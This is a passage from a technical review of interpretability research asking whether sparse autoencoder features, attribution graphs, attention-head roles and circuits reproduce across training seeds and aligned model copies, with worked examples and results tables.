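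Suppose a feature fires on four patches with a coefficient of 1. Its partner has the same direction and fires equally strongly, but on two of those patches and two others. Then $c = 1$, $r = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, so the layer error is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. Removing the partner reproduces the original edit no better than removing nothing, even though the decoder cosine is 1.

The formula also shows that the usual decoder-cosine cutoff of 0.7 is too low for this purpose. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - c^2\rho^2$. The error can be 0.25 or less only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has a layer error of at least 0.51, even if the features always fire together.

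To check the method, the study copied each dictionary and moved the encoder rows to other features while leaving the decoder directions in place. Every feature then had a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs in any setting passed the output test. The same problem can arise without deliberate shuffling. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compared two dictionaries with 22 known features. Even in the better dictionary, two of the 22 matched features had a cosine above 0.9999 but never fired when the known feature appeared alone, so removing them had no effect.

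Matching names don't guarantee matching effects either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* named features after the kinds of object on which they mostly fired. In 29 of the 30 failing pairs in which both features had a name, the names agreed. More than nine in ten features got no name, so the paper could not test whether features that pass keep their meaning.

The layer error predicted the output test well. With the same bound of 0.25, it was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71 was wrong for 57 to 86. The study added the layer error only after seeing the main results, but it again made fewer mistakes than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features. At layer 6 of DINOv2, computing the layer error took about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared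 with 1.08 seconds to run the later layers. The low pass rate there mostly reflects differences already present at layer 6, since the six later layers seldom change whether a pair passes.

Later layers can still separate two features that look alike. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse removals small enough that the rest of the network acts on them like a fixed matrix $J$. The similarity between the effects of two features is then

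$$\rho \cdot \frac{\langle Jd,\, Jd'\rangle}{\|Jd\|\,\|Jd'\|}.$$

Later layers can change the angle between the two directions, but they can't compensate for features that fire on different inputs. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.2) have a cosine of 0.98. If the next layer multiplies the second coordinate by 5, they become (1, 0) and (0.98, 1), with a cosine of 0.70. Conversely, a layer that adds the two coordinates gives the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same effect.

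One pair of DINOv2 features behaved like the first example on every set of images. Its layer error was 0.178, so it should have passed, but its output error was 0.451. These figures and the sizes of the two effects imply that the cosine between the effects fell from at least 0.91 at the edited layer to about 0.79 at the output. A researcher who relied on the layer error would have expected both features to produce the same edit.

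### Replacing one feature with several

A feature might fail the output test because the other dictionary splits it into several, so the study tried two replacements for the single partner. The first removed up to eight features, chosen one at a time to bring their combined contribution as close as possible to the original feature's. The second used a weighted sum of all the other dictionary's features, with weights fitted on separate images.

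| Replacement for the original feature | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its single partner | 304 of 2,560 pass | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Up to eight features | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Weighted sum of all features | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

Neither replacement helped much. Of the pairs with at least one cosine at or below 0.7, the weighted sum made at most 11 pass in any setting.

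The earlier example of coloured shapes shows why combining features can fail. One dictionary has a feature for "blue", while the other has features only for combinations, such as "blue square" and "blue circle". Removing all the blue combinations removes the shapes along with the colour. The best weighting removes half of the blue and half of the shape, for a layer error of 0.5. The second dictionary has enough directions to describe "blue", but its red and green features can't correct this error because they don't fire on blue objects.

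### Attribution graphs from two dictionaries

Decoder cosines are also a poor guide to how features in successive layers affect each other. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied how the output of a feed-forward block changes features in Pythia-160M's residual stream. They looked for cases in which a feature before the block and a feature of the block's output together predicted a feature after it. Removing the block's feature changed the later feature by at least two standard deviations in 38,125 cases. In 88 percent of these, neither earlier feature had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the later one. The figure was 54 percent in Gemma 3 4B, where they tested only the highest-ranked cases. These comparisons are between layers of one network, so they support using the network's derivatives to trace connections,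 as attribution graphs do.

Li asks how much of one dictionary's graph a researcher can calculate from another's. The theorem mentioned earlier covers the ideal case. As before, a graph is the product $W = EJD$ of the later dictionary's encoder rows, the network's derivatives and the earlier dictionary's decoder directions. If seed A's decoder directions are weighted sums of seed B's, with weights $M$, and its encoder rows are weighted sums of B's, with weights $N$, the same combinations of B's edges give A's edges exactly:

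$$W_A = N W_B M .$$

The features don't have to match one to one, and the dictionaries can have different sizes.

Suppose B has earlier features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose edges to a later feature have weights 2 and 4. If A has a feature halfway between them, along (0.71, 0.71), its edge to the later feature has weight $0.71 \cdot 2 + 0.71 \cdot 4 \approx 4.24$. If we match A's feature only to B's second feature, we get a weight of 2.83 and miss a third of the effect.

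Real dictionaries meet the theorem's conditions only approximately. Li trained pairs of TopK dictionaries at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M from six seeds, each with 16,384 features, 32 of them selected at a time. For every ordered pair of seeds, Li approximated each decoder direction and encoder row of one as a nonnegative combination of up to 32 vectors from the other. The score is the share of the graph's summed squared edge weights that the transferred graph reconstructs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a graph with no edges scores 0.

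| Part of A's graph | Features of B used | Method | Different seeds | Same start, different data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | All | One-to-one matching | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Whole graph | All | Sparse combinations | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Selected features only | All | Sparse combinations | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Selected features only | Selected only | One-to-one matching | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Selected features only | Selected only | Sparse combinations | 0.47 | 0.51 |

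On the whole graph, sparse combinations recover more than twice as much as one-to-one matching. Letting several features share a partner barely raises the score, to 0.25. Single features therefore differ more between dictionaries than the connections they describe together. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that subspaces recur when single features do not.

Part of the score comes from the method's flexibility. When Li randomly rotated the second dictionary, which destroys any real correspondence, sparse combinations still scored 0.13. The score was also still rising at the limit of 32 vectors, so it depends partly on that limit.

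The combinations are hard to read as translations of individual features. Only 20 percent of the decoder directions and 12 percent of the encoder rows had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.9. For 76 percent of the encoder rows, even a combination of 32 vectors didn't reach that threshold. The transferred graph can still score well because the score gives large edges much more weight than small ones. Longer training might improve the matches, since Li's dictionaries were trained on 200 million activations and several public ones on 8.2 billion tokens.

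### Features just below the cutoff

Researchers usually include in a graph only the features that a dictionary selects for a given token. On A's selected features, sparse combinations score 0.85 when they can use all of B's features, but 0.47 when limited to those B selects. Li's theorem explains the difference. The smaller graphs transfer exactly if the combinations for A's selected features use only features that B has also selected. In the example above, if B selects its second feature but not its first, its graph omits a direction that its dictionary contains, and the calculated edge falls from 4.24 to 2.83.

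When a selected feature in the later layer had a close counterpart (a decoder cosine of at least 0.9), the other dictionary selected that counterpart at the same position in only 84 percent of cases.

Li looked for the missing part of the graph by adding B's unselected features back, starting with those closest to the cutoff. Adding the closest tenth recovered 73 percent of the loss, while adding a random tenth recovered 11 percent. The closest tenth still contains about 1,600 features, compared with 32 selected ones, so recovering most of the loss would require adding many features.

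A small change can easily push features across the cutoff. On five public pairs of TopK dictionaries, the closest unselected feature typically had a margin between −0.018 and −0.008, and the cutoff was 6 to 15 percent of the largest score at the same position. Reducing one earlier feature's coefficient by only 10 percent changed the next dictionary's selection in 19 to 25 percent of cases. When completely removing a feature changed the selection, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in the coefficients. They accounted for only 5 percent in a public pair of ReLU dictionaries, whose coefficients don't jump. ReLU graphs might therefore lose less between seeds, but Li tested graph transfer only with TopK.

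These switches affect the dictionary's description more than the model itself. Li built a "margin graph", which adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then applies the TopK rule again. On the public pair for layers 3 and 4, this reduced the typical error in the predicted coefficient changes from 74 to 12 percent of the size of the true change. But when Li put the predicted coefficients back into the model, they gave worse predictions of how the model's preference for the correct verb form would change. The average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

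The reason is that swapping one feature for another changes the reconstruction by a large amount even when the activation has barely moved. On the public TopK pairs, such swaps typically changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation itself changed. The reconstruction error changed in the opposite direction and cancelled the excess. This result comes from one task and one pair of dictionaries, but it suggests that the drop from 0.85 to 0.47 overstates how much results from two seeds differ on what the model computes.

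### Effects in an aligned twin

The rest of this section is inference, because neither study changes the network. If a researcher converts A's dictionary for an aligned twin, corresponding features have the same direction by construction, so their decoder cosine is 1 and the layer error becomes $1 + r^2 - 2r\rho$. The code cosine $\rho$ must be at least 0.87 to keep this error within the bound of 0.25.

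McCann's rotated Pythia-70m models appear to be far from this level. The correlation between a feature's activity in two models was at most 0.44 on average. Correlation differs slightly from code cosine because it subtracts the average coefficient first, but the two are close for features that rarely fire. A code cosine of 0.44 would give a layer error of at least 0.81, not much better than removing nothing. McCann's averages don't give a pass rate, since some features may still pass and some dictionary features may never fire, but they make it unlikely that most features would have the same effect after the rotation.

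Training a separate dictionary on the twin adds a second source of error. Let $\Delta D$ and $\Delta E$ be the parts of A's decoder directions and encoder rows that combinations of the twin's features fail to reproduce, so that $D_A = D_B M + \Delta D$ and $E_A = N E_B + \Delta E$. Let $J'$ be the twin's matrix of derivatives in A's coordinates, and let $\Delta J = J' - J$. The twin's graph is $W_B = E_B J' D_B$. Subtracting the transferred graph, $N W_B M$, from A's own graph leaves an error of

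$$N E_B J\, \Delta D + \Delta E\, J D_A - N E_B\, \Delta J\, D_B M .$$

The first two terms are Li's error for two dictionaries of one network. The third term is new and comes from differences between the networks' computations. A poor alignment can also enlarge the first two terms by leaving the twin's features pointing in the wrong directions.

Li's score of 0.57 on the whole graph means that the squared norm of the first two terms is 0.43 of the graph's. If the third term were unrelated to them and had a squared norm of 0.20 on the same scale, the score would fall to 0.37. A researcher who saw only this score might attribute the whole shortfall of 0.63 to differences between the networks, although more than two thirds of it would also appear between two dictionaries of the same network.

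Even a small alignment error can change which features a TopK dictionary selects. At layer 4 of Pythia-70M, activations lie on average about 13 units from their mean. If encoder rows have a length of about 1, an error in a random direction that accounted for only 1 percent of the variance would typically move a feature's score by about 0.06. That is more than three times the typical gap between the cutoff and the closest unselected feature, so the selection would probably change at most positions. The graphs would then look different even if the twin's computation hardly differed from A's. Comparing how removing features affects each network's outputs would help to distinguish a change in selection from a difference in computation.

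## Whether attention heads and other circuit components reappear

Feature graphs depend on a dictionary as well as on the network, while circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks use components of the network itself. Even so, networks from two training runs may implement the same algorithm with heads that have different roles, or they may contain heads with the same roles that don't match one to one.

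### One algorithm in several versions

Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine pairs of elements from a group, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five objects. Given shuffles $a$ and $b$, the network had to output $ab$, the single shuffle with the same effect as doing both.

The networks solved this with representations. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

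$$\operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

which is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. If $c$ is the right answer, $abc^{-1}$ leaves every object in place and the score is as high as it can be.

A network can learn any of several representations. In the four-dimensional "standard" one, a candidate's score is the number of objects that $abc^{-1}$ leaves in place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and an answer off by one swap scores 2. A variant reverses the sign of the matrix for every shuffle that takes an odd number of swaps. An answer off by one swap then scores −2, and no wrong answer scores above 1.

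The variant separates the right answer from the others more clearly, and Chughtai and colleagues note that it performs better for weights of the same size. But among 50 networks that differed only in their seed, more learned the standard representation than the variant. Most networks used two representations, and some used more. As with the two clock frequencies, no rotation can turn the standard representation into the variant. Rotations preserve distances, and the matrices of two shuffles that differ by one swap are a distance of 2 apart in the standard representation and about 3.5 apart in the variant.

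The algorithm itself recurred in every network Chughtai and colleagues examined, across seven groups, two architectures and four seeds for each combination. Researchers have since disagreed about how to describe it, and Stander and colleagues proposed a different algorithm for the same kind of network. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed and combined them into one explanation. To test it, they used it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights, which was about three times faster than trying every input. The guarantee was at least 95 percent for 45 percent of their networks trained on shuffles of five objects. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The remaining networks may differ in some detail, or the calculation may be too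 pessimistic for them.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier researchers mistook differences between neurons for differences between algorithms. In their account, all networks that learn addition with wraparound approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. This more abstract description fits more networks, but it doesn't specify which frequencies a given network uses or which neurons carry them.

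### Roles that pass from one head to another

In language models, researchers usually trace one behaviour at a time. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed several circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They worked out one algorithm in detail, for a task in which the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Some heads detect the repeated name, and others pass this information to name-mover heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

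The heads that fill these roles can change during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after 30 billion. A head in layer 5 raised the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role late in training, just as a head in layer 11 took it over.

The algorithm changed much less. For each of its steps, Tigges and colleagues removed the heads with the relevant role and divided the effect by that of removing all heads that could contribute to the step. The ratio stayed fairly steady after the circuit had formed, generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that write the answer. This was true of every model size they tested from 160 million parameters up, with small differences. For example, the smallest of these models did not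 use one type of head that detects repeated names.

Tigges and colleagues identified the heads with each role anew at every checkpoint, so these ratios can stay high even when individual heads change. The study varied model size and training time but not the seed. Since each size is a separate training run with its own starting weights, two seeds of one size might well agree at least as closely as models of different sizes do. But the detailed evidence concerns one simple task, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

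Trott compared nine training runs with different seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For every head, Trott measured the average share of a token's attention that goes to the token just before it, a pattern that induction circuits depend on. The strongest previous-token head appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens). In larger models it appeared slightly earlier and became more selective.

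Its location was less consistent. In the smallest model, for instance, it tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Permutation alignment can't pair heads in different layers. Even when the heads form in the same layer, Trott's data don't show that they have the same function, because Trott measured only their attention and not their effect on the model's predictions.

The timing is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. Growth curves from two seeds of the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99, but curves from models of different sizes still reached 0.95. Any two curves that stay low, rise once at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly.

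### Matching heads by what they attend to

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of individual heads across seeds, in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 1,210 GPT-style transformers of 26 kinds, with 2 to 12 layers. Some kinds had feed-forward blocks and others only attention, and half used an optimiser with weight decay. They trained each kind from 50 different seeds, except the two 12-layer versions of GPT-2 small, which they trained from five seeds each.

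To score a head $h$, they ran 100 prompts through its network and through each of the $N-1$ others of the same kind. For a prompt $p$, $A_h(p)$ is the table of how much attention each token pays to each earlier token and to itself. The head's stability is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\ \max_{h'}\ \frac{1}{100}\sum_{p}\cos\big(A_h(p),\,A_{h'}(p)\big),$$

where $h'$ ranges over the heads in the same layer of network $n$. A score of 1 means that every other network has a head in that layer with the same attention pattern.

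In one eight-layer model, heads in the first layer had an average stability of about 1.0 and heads in the fifth about 0.70. Stability rose again towards the last layers. Most of the deeper models had a similar dip around the middle, and the dip was larger in models with more layers. Allowing heads to match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly.

Better alignment couldn't raise these scores, because none of a transformer's exact symmetries changes an attention pattern. Permutation alignment must also pair a layer's heads one to one, and a head's assigned partner can't be more similar to it than its best match. Reordering the heads therefore couldn't raise the fifth layer's average similarity above 0.70.

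Weight decay made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only ones, with almost no effect on perplexity. Bali and colleagues suggest that it does so by limiting weight growth. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable in every kind of model with at least four layers, although the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

Smaller query weights can also raise the score without making two heads attend to more similar tokens. Suppose one head attends more to the first of two tokens and another attends more to the second, each by a margin of 2 before the softmax, the function that turns raw values into shares of attention. Their patterns are (0.88, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.88), with a cosine of 0.27. If weight decay halves the margins, the cosine rises to 0.65, although the heads still attend most to different tokens. Comparing the tokens that heads attend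 to most would show how much of the improvement comes from flatter attention.

Bali and colleagues also tested whether unstable heads matter by switching off each head in one network and measuring the rise in perplexity. In deeper layers, switching off the less stable heads tended to raise perplexity more, which would make the heads that matter most there the hardest to find again. But they describe the correlations within layers as small and somewhat noisy. With eight heads in a layer, two unrelated quantities have a correlation beyond ±0.7 about one time in twenty. The result is a reason not to dismiss unstable heads, but it doesn't establish that they matter most.

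### What a best match leaves out

The best-match score allows several heads to share a partner. Suppose a layer of network A has three heads that attend to the previous token and one that attends to the first token, while B has one previous-token head and three first-token heads. Every head in A has a perfect match in B, so the layer scores 1.0. A one-to-one pairing would have to match two of A's previous-token heads with first-token heads in B. If the cosine between the two attention patterns were near zero, the average would be about 0.5.

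Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble others in their own layer, while heads in the middle layers are the most distinctive. A head is more likely to have a good match where many heads look alike, so some of the gap between the high scores at both ends of the network and the lower scores in the middle may reflect greater variety in the middle layers rather than less reproducibility. Subtracting the average similarity of different heads in the same layer would help separate variety from reproducibility.

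The score also depends on the length of the prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and attributed this to more varied interactions between tokens. But longer prompts lower the cosine even between heads that behave in a fixed way. Compare a head that always attends to the previous token with one that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their cosine is

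$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n}{n}},$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50.

Attention patterns also omit what a head writes to the residual stream. A name mover and a copy-suppression head can attend to the same name, but the name mover raises that name's probability and the copy-suppression head lowers it. Olsson and colleagues made a stronger claim about induction heads because they examined both the matrices that determine where a head attends and those that determine what it writes.

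Conversely, heads with different attention patterns can together produce the same output. Suppose a layer must write half of the previous token's vector plus a quarter of the vector from the token before that. In network A, one head attends only to the previous token and writes with a strength of 0.5, while another attends only to the earlier token and writes with a strength of 0.25. In network B, both heads put two thirds of their attention on the previous token and one third on the earlier one, and each writes with a strength of 0.375. The layers have the same output, but the best-match scores of A's heads are 0.89 and 0.45, an average of 0.67. That average is close to what Bali and colleagues measured in the fifth layer, although the example doesn't show that their networks differ in this way.

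*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) provides a controlled example of such freedom. The study trained transformers on sequences generated by several independent hidden processes. The networks represented the processes in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream, so a separate head could have tracked each one. Some heads did specialise in one process, but others shared a process or contributed to several. The task fixed only the combined contribution of all heads to each subspace. The study looked at how computation was divided within networks and did not test whether the division differs between seeds, but if training can divide the same computation in several ways, networks trained from different seeds could divide it differently.

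Real language models also seem to spread computations over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's attention matrices into simpler parts without assuming that each part belongs to one head. Most of the parts that determine where heads attend had nonzero weights in every head of their layer. The paper calls this only weak evidence for distributed computation, because a nonzero weight may not matter.

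Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream is more similar across seeds than individual heads are, as expected if the sum over heads recurs more reliably than the heads do. They compared residual streams with a rotation-invariant measure, which isn't on the same scale as the cosine between attention patterns, so the size of the gap means little.

### Removing corresponding components

A more direct test is to remove a component from one network and its counterpart from another, and compare the effects. McCann did this with the small bracket-counting networks that share input and output weights. McCann aligned four of them to the first, then replaced the output of one component at a time with its average value. There were ten components, presumably the eight attention heads and two feed-forward blocks. The table shows how far each aligned network's outputs were from the first network's,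 and how well the effects of the ten replacements correlated.

| Aligned network | Difference in outputs (Kullback–Leibler divergence) | Correlation of component effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000053 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.000190 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.000026 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.000024 | 0.52 |

The effects of removing components don't closely match across the networks, even though the outputs nearly agree. The network whose outputs are closest to the first network's has the removal effects that correlate least with the first network's. Alignment doesn't change what a network computes, so the small differences in outputs show only that both networks learned the task.

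With ten components, each correlation is very uncertain. An observed value of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. The networks' weights also still differed greatly after alignment, so a better alignment might have improved the agreement.

Unused heads may have contributed to the poor alignment. In the first network, removing either of two heads in the second layer had almost no effect, although their output weights were as large as those of heads that mattered. Nothing in training makes such heads similar across seeds, and McCann points out that they therefore account for much of the remaining difference in weights. An alignment that minimises this difference may pair a working head with an unused one.

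Pairing unused heads with each other would raise the correlation, because both would have effects near zero, while pairing them with used heads would lower it. Suppose four heads have effects of 10, 4, 0 and 0 in both networks. With the right pairing, the correlation is 1. If the alignment swaps the second head with an unused one, the correlation falls to 0.76, and if it swaps the first two heads, to 0.46. McCann's values lie between these. The networks have two layers of four heads each, which allows only 576 possible pairings, so a researcher could try them all to see whether another one makes the effects agree.

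Redundancy could lower the correlation even when heads are paired correctly. Suppose a later layer needs a signal of at least 1 to recognise an unmatched bracket. In one network, two heads each supply a signal of 1, so removing either has no effect. In the other, one head supplies the whole signal, so removing it causes an error. Both networks use the same algorithm, and removing both heads would cause the error in either network. McCann's first network contains two heads that carry weaker copies of signals from other heads.

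McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that language models also have backup heads, which increase their contribution when a researcher removes an important head, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). Tigges and colleagues removed all the heads with one role together, which makes the result depend less on how a network divides that role among them.

### Different circuits from the same network

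Comparing the circuits of two networks also requires a baseline, because circuit-finding methods often find different circuits in the same network. ACDC, a common method, tries removing one connection at a time and leaves it out if the model's output changes by less than a set threshold. If either of two connections is enough to preserve the output, ACDC can drop whichever it tests first and must then keep the other.

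Researchers often compare circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose a behaviour needs six particular connections plus one from each of four pairs of interchangeable connections. If two circuits each include a random connection from each pair, they match on two of the four pairs on average. With two matches, they share 8 of 12 distinct connections, for an index of 0.67, although they describe the same network equally well.

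Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this kind of variation in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They repeated the search on 100 resampled datasets and varied the wording of the prompts and the settings of the method. Nearly all these changes produced substantially different circuits. Part of the cause is that removing the same connection can have very different effects on two inputs of the same kind. Fast approximations add error, and a cutoff then keeps or drops connections based on small differences in score, much as the TopK rule does with features. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also warns that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit.

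Circuits with different connections can still implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models a copying task in which a sequence of five words reappears and the model must predict the word that followed it the first time. They ran ACDC separately on words from four frequency ranges and on a mixture, three times each, producing 75 circuits. Circuits for rare words were larger and contained different connections, but connections found for only one frequency range also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

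The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and removed components to confirm that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. Using the same tests, they found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

Some ways of testing a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of the selected heads, not just those in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit transferred to an aligned network could likewise seem to work because the test keeps much of that network's own computation.

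Counting shared components can also be misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks within the same model and found that their overlap depended on the method used to score components. Feed-forward blocks made up most of the overlap. Each layer has only one feed-forward block, so the blocks of two networks correspond by position without any matching. If nearly every circuit includes these blocks, they will raise the overlap between two seeds even when the circuits share no attention heads.

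This instability also affects the results of Tigges and colleagues, who searched for circuits with one of the methods that Méloux and colleagues found unstable and used only 70 examples for the name task. Some of the turnover they report in circuit components may therefore come from the search. The search is less likely to explain why heads gain or lose a role, because Tigges and colleagues measured each head's behaviour directly.

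### Algorithm, role or component

The algorithm recurs most reliably of the three levels. Roles recur too, but they can move to another head or layer, or spread over several heads. Individual heads recur least, except in the first layers, where many are alike. The evidence for algorithms is strongest in small networks trained on mathematical tasks, where researchers varied the seed and could describe the whole computation. In language models, Tigges and colleagues traced a complete algorithm without varying the seed. Trott varied the seed, as did Bali and colleagues, but both studies compared only attention patterns.

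A researcher who finds that head 6 of layer 4 is a name mover should therefore not assume that the paired head in an aligned twin is one too. The paired head is a sensible place to look first, but a head in another layer may have the role instead. As with induction heads, testing every head in the twin for the behaviour that defines a name mover would find it.
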